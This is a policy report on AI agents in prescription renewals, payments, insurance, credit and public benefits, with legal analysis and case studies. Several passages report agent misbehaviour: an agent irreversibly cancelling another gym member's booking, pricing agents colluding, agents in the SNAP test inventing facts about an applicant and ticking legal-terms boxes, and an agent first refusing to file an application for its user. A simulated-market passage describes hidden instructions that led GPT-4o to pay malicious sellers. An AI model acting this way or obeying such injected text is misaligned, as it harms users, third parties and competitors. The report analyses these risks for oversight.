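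Utah has published how often doctors agree with its AI, but it matters more to patients whether prescription renewals by an agent lead to fewer strokes or more poisonings. The state plans to track emergency hospital visits, delays and satisfaction. Without a comparison group, however, it could not tell whether the agent had caused a fall in hospital visits. A stronger trial would randomly assign eligible patients to the agent or to ordinary renewal. Doctors would then judge the results from the full medical record, without knowing whether the agent had made the decision.

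Medicare could learn more by giving some requests to human reviewers alone and others to reviewers with AI, under the same rules. It would also need to follow patients who went without treatment, because a person who is refused an injection may recover anyway or turn to stronger painkillers.

The long-term effects are largely unknown. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite a review that found 83% of agent evaluations measured technical correctness and only 5% measured behaviour over a longer period. In Utah, the most important period begins when doctors stop checking each renewal. Rare drug interactions will then have more chances to occur, and patients may learn which answers get them a refill. The overall results also do not show whether people who speak little English get more wrong renewals than others.

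## What happens when agents handle money, credit and insurance?

Someone has to bear the loss when money goes to the wrong place, and lawmakers had human customers in mind when they wrote the rules for deciding who. This is a risk of using agents in finance, even though finance looks safer for them than medicine because a wrong payment, unlike a stroke, can be reversed.

The effects also depend a lot on whom the agent works for. A consumer's agent pays bills, switches accounts or invests for the person who chose it. When a firm uses an agent to check identities, freeze accounts, grant credit or settle insurance claims, the people affected usually have no say in whether it does so.

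AI agents already make payments for consumers. Alipay, a Chinese payment company, has claimed that its AI payment service handled more than 120 million transactions in one week. In the UK, the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, commissioned the independent Mills Review. The review found one in five adults open to AI making decisions for them, according to *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026) by GoCardless, a payment company with an interest in such customers.

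### One payment from start to finish

In this invented example, Amina, a home carer in Leeds, asks an agent on her phone to find car insurance as good as her present policy for no more than £600. This instruction is the agent's mandate. A program can easily check whether a policy is within the £600 limit, but not whether it is "as good as" her present one, which for Amina includes cover for driving between her clients' homes.

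Software can keep a reliable record of what Amina asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed records to link a user's instructions to a particular purchase and payment. Such a record would prove that she set a limit of £600, but it wouldn't settle what she meant by a policy as good as her old one.

Amina's agent compares 40 insurance quotes and buys a £560 policy that excludes driving for work. She doesn't see the exclusion or the other 39 quotes. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from a forum of four UK regulators, warns that users may struggle to follow an agent that compares offers, accepts terms and pays almost simultaneously.

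The insurer also needs to know who is buying. As Genasci Smith and colleagues explain, an agent currently presents the credentials its user has shared, so the insurer can't tell Amina's agent from Amina herself. The insurer can't know about the £600 limit, so it can't refuse a request that exceeds it. Genasci Smith and colleagues want sellers and banks to be able to verify the user's identity, the company that controls the agent, and what the user has authorised it to do.

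For most online payments, banks in the EU and UK must check two independent factors, such as the customer's phone and fingerprint, and tie the approval to the amount and the payee. If Amina approves £560 for this insurer, the agent can't then send £700 to another one. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes finance chiefs adding a similar protection to company payments, because approval is useless if the agent controls what happens afterwards. But if Amina has let the agent pay by itself, she gave her approval before anyone knew the price or the insurer.

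In a live UK test in September 2026, GoCardless and Trussell, a charity that supports food banks, let donors arrange a recurring gift by chatting with an agent, but donors still had to confirm the payment in a checkout inside the chat. GoCardless concludes in *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) that payments straight from a bank account suit agents better than cards. GoCardless sells such payments, and a test with one charity, in which donors confirmed the payments themselves, is weak evidence for that conclusion.

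Six weeks after the purchase, Amina skids into a wall on her way to a client. The insurer refuses to pay the £3,000 repair bill because she was driving for work. She asks her bank for the £560 back, and the bank replies that she authorised the payment.

### When has a customer authorised a payment?

In the EU and UK, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. A correct password doesn't necessarily prove consent. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If someone has misused a lost or stolen card or login, the customer may have to pay up to €50 of the loss in the EU or £35 in the UK. Customers who acted fraudulently or with gross negligence can lose the whole amount.

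A customer who gives a banking password to an unlicensed agent may be grossly negligent, and would then get no refund for an unauthorised payment. If the agent's provider is licensed to initiate payments, the bank must refund the customer first and can then recover the money from the provider if the provider was at fault. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports the FCA's view that some agent products may need authorisation from the day they launch, while others may grow into regulated activity later.

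In the United States, a customer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 after that, and a customer who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose more. Regulation E sets these limits. But under its official commentary, a customer who gives someone access to an account is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority given, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The regulators had relatives and co-workers in mind, and it is unsettled whether the rule also covers access given to an AI agent or the company behind it.

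The table applies these rules to Amina, as if she lived in each place.

| What happens | EU and UK | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses her stolen login | The bank refunds her, apart from at most €50 or £35, unless she was grossly negligent | She loses at most $50 if she reports it promptly |
| The agent spends £640 despite her limit | Unclear, because she consented only up to £600 but the agent used valid credentials | Probably her loss, if the agent or its provider counts as someone she gave access to |
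| Hidden text on a website makes the agent pay a fraudster | Unclear, because she never chose this payee but let the agent choose one | Unclear for the same reason |
| The agent buys the wrong policy for £560 | She authorised it | She authorised it |

Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to reimburse most people up to £85,000 if they are tricked into sending a bank transfer to a fraudster. That scheme might help in the third case, but its rules are written for customers who were deceived themselves, and in this case the fraudster deceived her software.

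Amina's problem is in the last row. Payment law protects her from payments she didn't agree to, but she agreed to this one. She could have cancelled the policy within 14 days if she had noticed the exclusion. Even a full refund would cover less than a fifth of her repair bill, so she would have to pursue the agent's provider for the rest. That may be hard if she used a general-purpose chatbot. According to GoCardless' *AI Adoption Plan* (2026), the Mills Review found that about a quarter of UK consumers trust such tools for financial advice, often without realising that the usual routes for complaints and compensation won't apply.

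The Mills Review acknowledges that the UK's payment rules assume a human approves each transaction. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) presents the review as a call for tougher rules, whereas GoCardless reports that the review finds the existing framework sound and mainly calls for ways to prove an agent's identity, limit its authority and switch it off. In July 2026 the Treasury promised a consultation that would cover legal liability when agents make payments. By October the FCA was planning a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). A month later, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. These expectations don't change the refund rules,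 which are set in legislation.

### Conflicts of interest

Suppose Amina's new insurer pays the agent's provider £30 for each customer, and a policy with cover for work was available for £520. The agent's choice has cost her £40 even before the accident. If the provider steered a million people this way, they would lose £40 million in total and the provider would earn £30 million. Few of them would find out, and those who did would be unlikely to sue over £40.

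The DRCF warns that undisclosed partnerships may influence what agents do. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of Alexa for Shopping, an Amazon agent that uses a customer's shopping history, preferences and audio data. Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs its own products against alternatives, or whether profit margins and advertising affect the recommendations. The company has an incentive and the means to steer people, but this doesn't show that it does so.

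Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client. It would apply only within the task that the user delegated, and it would require an agent's developer and deployer to:

- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees
- keep the agent from steering users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests
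- use data from the task only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else
- get the user's express consent before certain high-stakes actions, or in sensitive domains such as finance.

The August 2026 brief proposes placing the duty on companies because software is not a legal person and has no assets to pay damages with. It argues that courts probably would not find such a duty in existing law, so legislators or regulators would have to create it. The AI AGENT Act, a US bill that was still a discussion draft when the brief appeared, would prohibit agents from benefiting their provider to the user's detriment.

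The duty would be hard to enforce. Genasci Smith and colleagues admit that disclosure alone fails, because it helps only people with the time and skill to evaluate it. A regulator would have to find out what else was on offer and decide whether the agent's choice was reasonable. That is easy if two policies are identical except that one costs £40 more, but harder if the insurer that pays commission also settles claims faster. It is also doubtful whether the firm that trained the model should be held responsible for a referral fee it knows nothing about, when a comparison site built the agent and negotiated the fee.

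The consent requirement could make a financial agent much less useful. Genasci Smith and colleagues say they want a targeted safeguard, not human approval of every action. But if a law applied the requirement to all financial services, Amina would have to approve every bus fare. It would be more practical to require consent only above a certain amount or when the payee is new.

Loyalty to the user can also harm other people. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let it cancel other members' reservations, so it cancelled the reservation of the person ahead of him. He moved from fourth to third, and the agent couldn't undo the cancellation. A duty owed only to the user would not protect the person who lost their place. The gym's server didn't enforce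 the rule the gym intended, and SC Media points out that a brokerage would have the same problem if its app displayed a limit on order size but its servers accepted larger orders.

### When the firm's agent decides

The Singapore bank DBS uses AI models and agents to detect fraud as it happens, draft reports of suspicious transactions, and sort corporate customers by money-laundering risk, according to a Chinese-language report in The Business Times. Someone can still correct a draft report, but an agent that can freeze accounts needs to be far more accurate. Few of a bank's customers are criminals, so even a low error rate could freeze the accounts of many innocent customers.

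Suppose a bank has a million accounts and criminals use 1,000 of them to launder money. An agent catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 900 criminal accounts and 9,990 innocent ones, so about 92% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. If analysts examine the flags first, they waste most of their time on innocent customers. If the agent freezes every flagged account, almost 10,000 innocent customers can't use their accounts to pay for food or rent.

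A bank may not be able to tell a customer why her account was blocked. In the UK, it can be a crime for bank staff to reveal that they have reported a suspicion of money laundering, since this could warn a criminal. The customer then can't respond to the suspicion, and fair procedure depends almost entirely on whether the bank checks its own work. But stolen money can leave an account within minutes, and a bank that always waits for an analyst will sometimes lose a victim's savings. The bank could let the agent hold one suspicious transfer while the customer keeps using her card for everyday purchases, and require an analyst's decision before blocking the whole account.

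An agent handling credit applications can treat people unequally before anyone makes a decision. It might ask one applicant for a single pay slip and another for six months of bank statements. If the second applicant gives up, the lender records a withdrawal instead of a refusal, so a check of refusal rates misses the unequal treatment. To detect it, lenders would have to compare what their agents ask of different groups as well as how often each group is refused. An ordinary credit score avoids this problem because it uses the same inputs for everyone, although EU law restricts decisions that rely heavily on an automated score.

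Insurance claims allow a simpler safeguard, in which an insurer could let the agent pay small claims by itself and leave every refusal to a person. If the agent wrongly pays a claim, even a fraudulent one, the insurer that chose it loses the money, but a wrong refusal may leave a family with a flooded kitchen. The limit for automatic payments would have to be low because fraudsters would take advantage of it.

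### Experiments in simulated markets

Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025) built *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. The customers' agents searched for things like a restaurant meal or a home repair, compared offers and paid. The best models came close to the ideal result, but only when the search gave them good options. All the models tended to accept the first offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer. If Amina's agent had behaved like this, the insurer that replied first would have had a large advantage over the one with the right policy.

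Some of the simulated businesses also tried to manipulate the customers' agents, for example with hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all the attacks, while GPT-4o could be led to send every payment to the malicious sellers. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The difference between them is still a good reason not to write liability rules that assume a careful customer would have noticed something wrong.

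Sellers' agents may learn to keep prices high. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs compete by setting prices. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate. Their profits were still typically 70 to 90% of the way from the normal competitive level to what a perfect cartel would make. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut prices too for a while, which made the undercutting unprofitable. Both then gradually returned to the high price.

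These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which would be far too slow for most real markets. Language models need much less time. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, 2024) found that GPT-4 pricing agents settled above the competitive price within 300 rounds. Small, seemingly innocent changes to their instructions considerably affected how high prices went. An insurer could therefore raise its customers' premiums through a phrase in a prompt that its lawyers would not think to check.

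*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, 2025) reports a similar result in simulated securities trading. The trading programs kept profits above the competitive level without any agreement. In some conditions, this happened because a shared bias in how they learned kept all of them from trading more aggressively, not because of strategy.

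All these markets are much simpler than real ones, where new competitors can enter and customers can walk away. The results show that agents can collude without being told to, but not how common this is. The DRCF treats the risk as significant and tells businesses to keep it in mind when they use agents to set prices.

### When many agents act alike

Agents that never interact can still cause trouble if they all react to the same event in the same way. Ordinary trading programs did this on 6 May 2010, when one began to sell 75,000 US stock futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. Other programs began to pass the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. The main US share indices fell by another 5 to 6% within minutes before recovering.

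Consumers' agents could do similar harm to a bank by moving many customers' savings at once. Suppose that customers with a fifth of a bank's £10 billion in deposits tell their agents to keep their savings wherever the interest is highest. A rival raises its rate by a quarter of a percentage point, and £2 billion leaves in an afternoon. A customer with £10,000 gains £25 a year from the move, so each agent has done its job well. But if the bank has only £1.5 billion in ready cash, it is in serious trouble. In March 2023, human customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day because they were afraid. Agents might empty a bank just as quickly for a slightly higher interest rate.

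Agents at different firms can all turn away the same people. Suppose that each of five lenders wrongly refuses 10% of applicants who could repay a loan. If the lenders' mistakes are independent, all five will refuse only one such applicant in 100,000 (0.1 to the fifth power). If they make the same mistakes because they use the same model and data, all five will refuse 10,000 in 100,000. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of any one lender won't reveal the difference, and only a regulator that can compare decisions across lenders will see it.

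So far, regulators have mostly warned about these risks and have not measured them. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that wider use of AI could lead firms to take similar positions and make a shock worse. It also said a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had listed firms' similar market behaviour and dependence on a few suppliers among the main risks. The DRCF adds that a network of agents can cause harm even if each agent looks harmless, which makes the harm hard to detect and to attribute to anyone.

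### Singapore's guidelines and runtime checks

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has gone further than most in describing how firms should control their agents. Its AI risk management guidelines, issued on 7 October 2026, apply to all financial institutions and, as Digital Policy Alert notes, explicitly include AI agents. From October 2027, institutions should have an inventory of their AI uses and a way to assess the risks, including how much autonomy each system has. They have another year to put testing, monitoring and human control in place.

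The controls an AI system needs depend on its risk. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that basic policies are enough for AI that proofreads emails, but systems for credit and insurance underwriting need stricter controls because they may unfairly deny people a service. Institutions also remain accountable for AI they buy. If they can't bring its risks within acceptable limits, they should consider restricting, suspending or replacing it. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for agents.

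A separate white paper from July 2026 is more specific. MAS wrote it with banks, insurers and technology companies, and it proposes a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, or SAFR. "Runtime" means the moment when the agent tries to act. SAFR places a check between the agent's decision and its execution, and Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes its parts. In an invented example, an insurer's agent wants to pay 1,800 Singapore dollars for a burst pipe:

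1. The agent submits a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence.
2. The system verifies the agent's identity against a register, so that an unknown program can't order a payment.
3. It looks up the relevant rules, which may come from the law, the insurer's policies, the product's terms or a customer's mandate.
4. It chooses one of four outcomes. It may execute the payment automatically because the sum is under 2,000 dollars, escalate it to a person because the customer changed her bank details yesterday, deny it because the policy had lapsed, or let it through and flag it for monitoring.
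5. It records the decision in a log to which entries can only be added, and which shows if anyone has tampered with it.

An institution can build an agent that produces this record or install a gateway that intercepts an existing agent's requests. Fintech News Singapore lists examples from Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Manulife and others. These are the participants' own accounts of applying the framework, so they are weak evidence of how many bad payments it would stop.

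SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it is not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation and does not anticipate either. But Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, also from a law firm, advises companies to expect questions about it in future inspections, because earlier voluntary frameworks from MAS later shaped its supervision. It also describes a larger change in the framework, which replaces a human approver with a rule that a machine can check.

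Such a check can catch only what its rules cover. One that compared Amina's purchase with her £600 limit would have approved it, because a program cannot easily test whether a policy is "as good as my present policy". The check also relies on the agent's account of its evidence unless the institution verifies the facts separately, and its rules may be out of date. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB recalls asking a senior banker whether a bank could adjust an agent's authority immediately when circumstances change. The banker had no ready answer and said the question needed more study.

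Even with good rules, an institution sees only its own agents. In a falling market, agents at a thousand firms could each propose a sale within their limits, and every sale would pass its own firm's checks.

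## What happens when agents handle benefits and social services?

Governments automated parts of their benefits systems long before AI agents were available, and two of these attempts became national scandals. Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a fixed formula, and Dutch officials in the childcare benefits affair relied partly on a risk score. In both countries, a flawed inference about someone's income or honesty led to a demand for money that the person had little chance of successfully challenging.

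### Robodebt

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015, the government compared the earnings people had reported with yearly figures from the tax office. Its system divided the yearly figure by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result didn't match the reported amount, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*.

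This method only works for people with steady earnings. Suppose a man earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other half. His 26,000 dollars average 1,000 a fortnight over the year, so he seems to have hidden 1,000 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights when he truthfully reported no income. To clear his name, he might have to find pay slips from several years earlier.

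Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government admitted in court that it had no proper legal basis for these debts. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher number of victims, more than 500,000.

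A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017. Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) suggest that about four in five of the scheme's 1.15 million reviews came after that. Ministers kept defending the scheme after people had complained, so better software would not have solved this problem.

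iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the inquiry's description of the automation as "extremely rigid". An agent with access to payroll records might have looked up the man's actual fortnightly pay and found no debt. But the rigid formula was easier to challenge because it was the same for everyone, so one class action could cover hundreds of thousands of people. If an agent had estimated each person's income differently, lawyers might have had to reconstruct what it did in each case.

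Compensation for robodebt has been slow. The first settlement, in 2021, was worth A$112 million, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million. About 125,000 registered claimants will share it, as Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, which comes to an average of A$3,800 each. People who want an individual assessment will have to wait for their money until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, 13 years after the scheme began.

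### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance and can reclaim it if they weren't entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of errors and fraud, partly based on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. According to a 2021 report by Amnesty International, the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

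The officials also applied very harsh rules. Parents could lose a whole year's allowance over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, so many suddenly owed tens of thousands of euros. The model caused only part of this harm, since investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency.

Early estimates were that about 26,000 parents had been wrongly accused, and later counts are higher. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned a month later. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality discriminatory and fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros in 2021.

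Unlike Robodebt's automatic debts, cases in the Dutch system went to a human reviewer. This gave parents little protection, because the reviewer didn't know why the model had flagged a case and had to apply a rule that punished small mistakes severely.

### Why US states want to automate

US states run Medicaid, which provides health insurance for people with low incomes, and the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps them buy food. A July 2025 federal law, H.R. 1, has made both programmes harder to administer. The Southern Maryland Chronicle reports that states will have to verify that many adults complete 80 hours of work or other qualifying activity each month. The states' share of SNAP's administrative costs rises from 50% to 75%.

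States whose payment error rate is above 6% will also have to pay part of the benefits. Maryland's rate was 13.64% in the 2024 fiscal year, which could cost the state up to $240 million a year. Many offices are short of staff. Pennsylvania's human services department had nearly 400 open positions, according to *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?*, an article by Propel, which makes an app for people on food benefits.

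The penalty gives states a good reason to check incomes carefully, but it could also encourage them to cut people off. The payment error rate covers overpayments and underpayments to households that receive SNAP. Wrongful refusals and closures count towards a separate measure, which doesn't trigger the penalty, so closing Dana's file in the invented case would not count as a payment error. If an agent closed every doubtful case, the state's payment error rate could fall even though many of those households still qualified.

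In a 2025 survey by NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, 88% of states had policies or other requirements for responsible AI use, and 84% were making inventories of their AI systems (*Beyond Generation*, 2026). NASCIO expects states to give agents autonomy more slowly than they adopted generative AI, partly because of old computer systems and resistance from staff. Alaska is considering adding form filling and eligibility checks to its public portal, according to PYMNTS's *States Test AI Agents to Speed Up Government Services*.

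### Tools that act and tools that advise

SNAP offices already use software that changes people's cases, but most of it is much simpler than an AI agent. *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), from the Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency that oversees the programme, describes many of these tools. Many are "bots" that follow fixed rules and leave anything requiring judgement to a caseworker.

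| State | What the software does | Does it change the case? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Kentucky, New Mexico | Processes a household's periodic report if nothing has changed | Yes, but a caseworker handles incomplete reports and any changes |
| Georgia | Fills in a renewal and flags mismatches | No, a caseworker reviews and renews it |
| New Mexico | Updates an address or authorised representative from what the household told a chatbot | Yes |
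| Texas | Compares cases with death records and triggers a notice of adverse action | Yes, but only for one-person households and perfect matches |

Processing a report of no changes is fairly safe because the household normally keeps its benefits. The Texas bot's task is more serious because it begins to take a benefit away. Its narrow scope limits the danger, and someone wrongly recorded as dead would at least receive a letter they could object to. New Mexico's update is riskier than it looks because an authorised representative can act for a household. If the bot entered the wrong person, a stranger could gain control of someone's case.

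A state only has to notify the Food and Nutrition Service before it introduces bots like these, but it needs prior approval to use AI. It must explain how the AI could affect people's access to benefits, and how the state will limit bias and monitor accuracy. It must also be able to audit the AI's individual actions when someone appeals. In Dana's case, the office would have to be able to trace the 2,850 dollars to a month with three paydays.

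The newer tools based on language models mostly advise. In May 2026, the nonprofit Code for America and Anthropic announced the SNAP Policy Navigator, which uses Claude. A caseworker might ask how a change in income affects a client's benefits. The tool searches federal, state and county policies and returns an answer with its sources and suggested next steps. Jana Rhyu of Code for America said the tool clarifies policy for the caseworker, who still makes the decision, according to Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026).

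This is a sensible division of work, because a caseworker can open the cited rule and check it before anyone loses money. But the check depends on her having time, and both organisations promote the tool as a way to help overburdened staff work faster. Code for America (2026) says that verified policies support every response, but its announcement gives no error rate. The partners also plan tools that review eligibility documents and draft letters to claimants. A tool that reads Dana's pay slips could influence her case more than one that explains the rules, even if a caseworker still makes the final decision.

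An agent that prepares work but doesn't submit it falls between these tools and a fully automated office. Nava, a company that builds digital services for governments, has designed one for caseworkers who help people apply for benefits. The agent fills in the application from the person's existing records, and the caseworker then reviews it. Nava hopes this will give caseworkers more time to talk to clients and discover other needs.

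Florida's legislature has budgeted for an AI system to check people's eligibility for SNAP, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*. Maryland is leading a project with other states to build AI that checks whether people meet the work requirements. Maryland's policy forbids automated decisions without human input, and the state will first test the tools away from real cases.

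### Decisions that US law reserves for public employees

Dana's agent would have trouble operating legally in SNAP as it stands. The Food and Nutrition Act requires states to use "merit" employees, public servants whom the state hires under rules meant to keep out political favouritism, for the central parts of the work. According to the Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Nonmerit Personnel in SNAP Administration* (2024), only these employees may:

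- interview applicants
- determine whether a household is eligible
- handle appeals and complaints about a particular household's eligibility or benefits
- act on information that could affect a household's eligibility or the amount it receives.

Other staff, such as contractors, may scan documents and run data matches. With federal approval, they may also schedule interviews and help people apply. They may not change any field that could affect someone's benefits. A contractor could therefore run the payroll match in Dana's renewal, but only a merit employee could stop her payments.

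The 2024 rules were written for people, but the Food and Nutrition Service's guidance on automation applies the merit requirements to bots too. Bots are still allowed to process reports that show no changes, probably because those reports require no decisions.

Experience with contractors explains much of the federal caution. The Food and Nutrition Service found that states had built complicated processes with many handoffs and had used private staff who lacked expertise. The resulting failures cost the federal government a lot of money and harmed many applicants. The Service had warned states in November 2009 that outsourcing was making it harder for people to enrol. An office that divides a renewal among several AI agents could recreate the handoffs, even if each agent knows the rules better than the contractors did.

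The requirement may now be weakening. In March 2025, the federal Office of Personnel Management advised states that they could choose their own staffing methods unless another law requires a particular one. The Food and Nutrition Act still contains such a requirement. In a memo of 14 May, *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), the Food and Nutrition Service says it is reviewing how the advice and the Act fit together. Meanwhile, states can propose demonstration projects in which other staff make eligibility decisions.

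North Carolina is using the new guidance more modestly. Its health department, NCDHHS, says that someone hired on merit in one county may still count as a merit employee when another county hires them through an agency. Opponents of further change include the anti-hunger group FRAC, whose *SNAP Merit Staff Preserve Program Integrity* argues that the rules are complex and that public employees have the training and political independence to apply them.

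The May memo concerns people and does not authorize software to decide cases. But if a state can hand eligibility decisions to a contractor, that contractor may have its own AI agent do most of the work and pay someone to approve the results. A careful demonstration project would therefore have to report how the contractor's staff reached their decisions, as well as who employed them.

### Guidance for agencies

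A benefits office considering an AI agent has to decide which tasks to give it before deciding how to supervise it. The *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (2026), from the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, offers state and local governments a framework for this decision. According to a federal summary, it covers oversight, security, transparency and accountability. In offices that run Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, a cash benefit, the playbook can help managers identify where AI would improve their work and where human review remains essential. Managers should consider privacy, bias and reliability before they adopt a system.

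For an office like Dana's, this planning might lead to an agent that gathers pay slips and calculates her income but cannot change her status. Managers could also decide in advance what evidence would make them stop using it. Such guidance can't compel an agency to take either step, and a state facing a $240 million penalty may be tempted to skip the planning.

Code for America's chief executive, Amanda Renteria, told Axios that states should try new systems in small counties first and watch for sharp drops in eligibility. This is good advice, but drops caused by an agent are difficult to spot at the moment. SNAP participation had already fallen by more than 3 million people across 36 states by January 2026, according to Center on Budget and Policy Priorities figures cited by Route Fifty. If an agent wrongly closed another 1,000 cases, they might go unnoticed in the general decline. A state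 could detect wrongful closures more easily by comparing the pilot counties with similar counties that hadn't adopted the agent.

### Home care and child protection

Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care under Medicaid, and thousands of residents lost hours. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued the state, told Axios that officials had not projected how large the cuts would be. For more than a year and a half, nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked, and De Liban eventually worked it out himself.

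For a disabled person, losing hours of care may mean going without help to get out of bed. The algorithm wasn't an AI agent, but an agent that could write the algorithm's result directly into care plans might make the same cuts faster.

In child protection, the best evidence also comes from scoring systems. Since 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a model to help staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In a 2022 study, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues examined four years of these decisions. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between its investigation rates for reports about Black and white children would have been 20%. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. This is a good reason to keep experienced staff in these decisions, but the study covers only one county and provides little evidence of how well an agent would investigate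 a family or remove a child from home.

### The UK and Australia

The UK is also buying AI for its public services, and its benefits system already uses machine learning. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, says the public sector had more than 1,500 AI contracts by 2026, worth a reported £3.35 billion. These contracts cover all kinds of AI, so they don't show how many agents are in use.

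The UK Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. Staff make the final decision. An internal assessment made public in 2024 found that the model selected people for investigation at different rates depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality. Like the Dutch model, it determines whom officials examine, and their checks can delay even the payments they approve.

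Mackenzie-Gray Scott wants public bodies to obtain authorisation for each specific use of an AI system, and to seek it again before using the system for anything else. This rule would suit agents well, because an office that gave a letter-sorting agent a tool for suspending payments would have to justify the change. He also proposes expiry dates for approvals of high-risk systems and mandatory incident reports, which would require an office to disclose a batch of wrongful suspensions.

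In Australia, the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review and a body that could audit the systems. It also recommended that departments tell people in plain language when they use automation, and publish the rules and algorithms for experts to examine. The government promised in November 2023 to develop such a framework. Publishing Robodebt's rules would have revealed that it divided annual income by 26 to estimate what people earned each fortnight. To examine an AI agent, outside experts would also need records of its actions in individual cases.

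### Two consumer agents apply for food benefits

Claimants may start using agents before benefits offices do, since anyone with a subscription can ask one to fill in a form. Propel's *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?* describes a test of two agents, ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork, on California's and Florida's official application websites. The testers first typed only "Apply for food stamps for me." They then gave the agents details of an invented applicant, Jane Smith, who lives alone, has no income, pays $1,000 a month in rent and has $5,000 in the bank. They told the agents not to submit the form.

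Claude and ChatGPT both found the right websites and programme, even though neither site uses the phrase "food stamps". Both also worked out the postcode and could pause and go back. Claude at first refused to apply on the user's behalf, but agreed to help fill in the form. ChatGPT began immediately, then stopped to ask whether the user wanted to sign in.

The difficulties began with details that were missing, wrong or sensitive.

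| Task | ChatGPT Agent | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|
| A phone number with one digit too many | Cut off the last digit without noticing the mistake | Noticed the mistake and cut off the last digit anyway |
| Marital status of someone "single" | Correct | Contradicted what the user had said |
| A missing Social Security number | Wrote that she had none and would provide it later | Wrote that she had applied for one |
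| A bank statement | Uploaded it but did not mention that the balance was different | Could not upload it but pointed out the different balance |
| A box confirming that the user had read the legal terms | Ticked it | Ticked it |
| Completing the form within an hour without help | Failed | Failed |

Some of these mistakes could cause an applicant to lose her benefits. Jane may miss her interview, for example, if the office can't reach her by phone. The statements about her Social Security number are worse, because the agents invented facts about her to get past a question. Propel suggests that the goal of finishing the form conflicted with the goal of avoiding sensitive data. The agents could have left the question blank or asked her. An incomplete form is often safer than a false one, because a SNAP applicant needs to submit only a name, address and signature to start the office's 30-day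 deadline.

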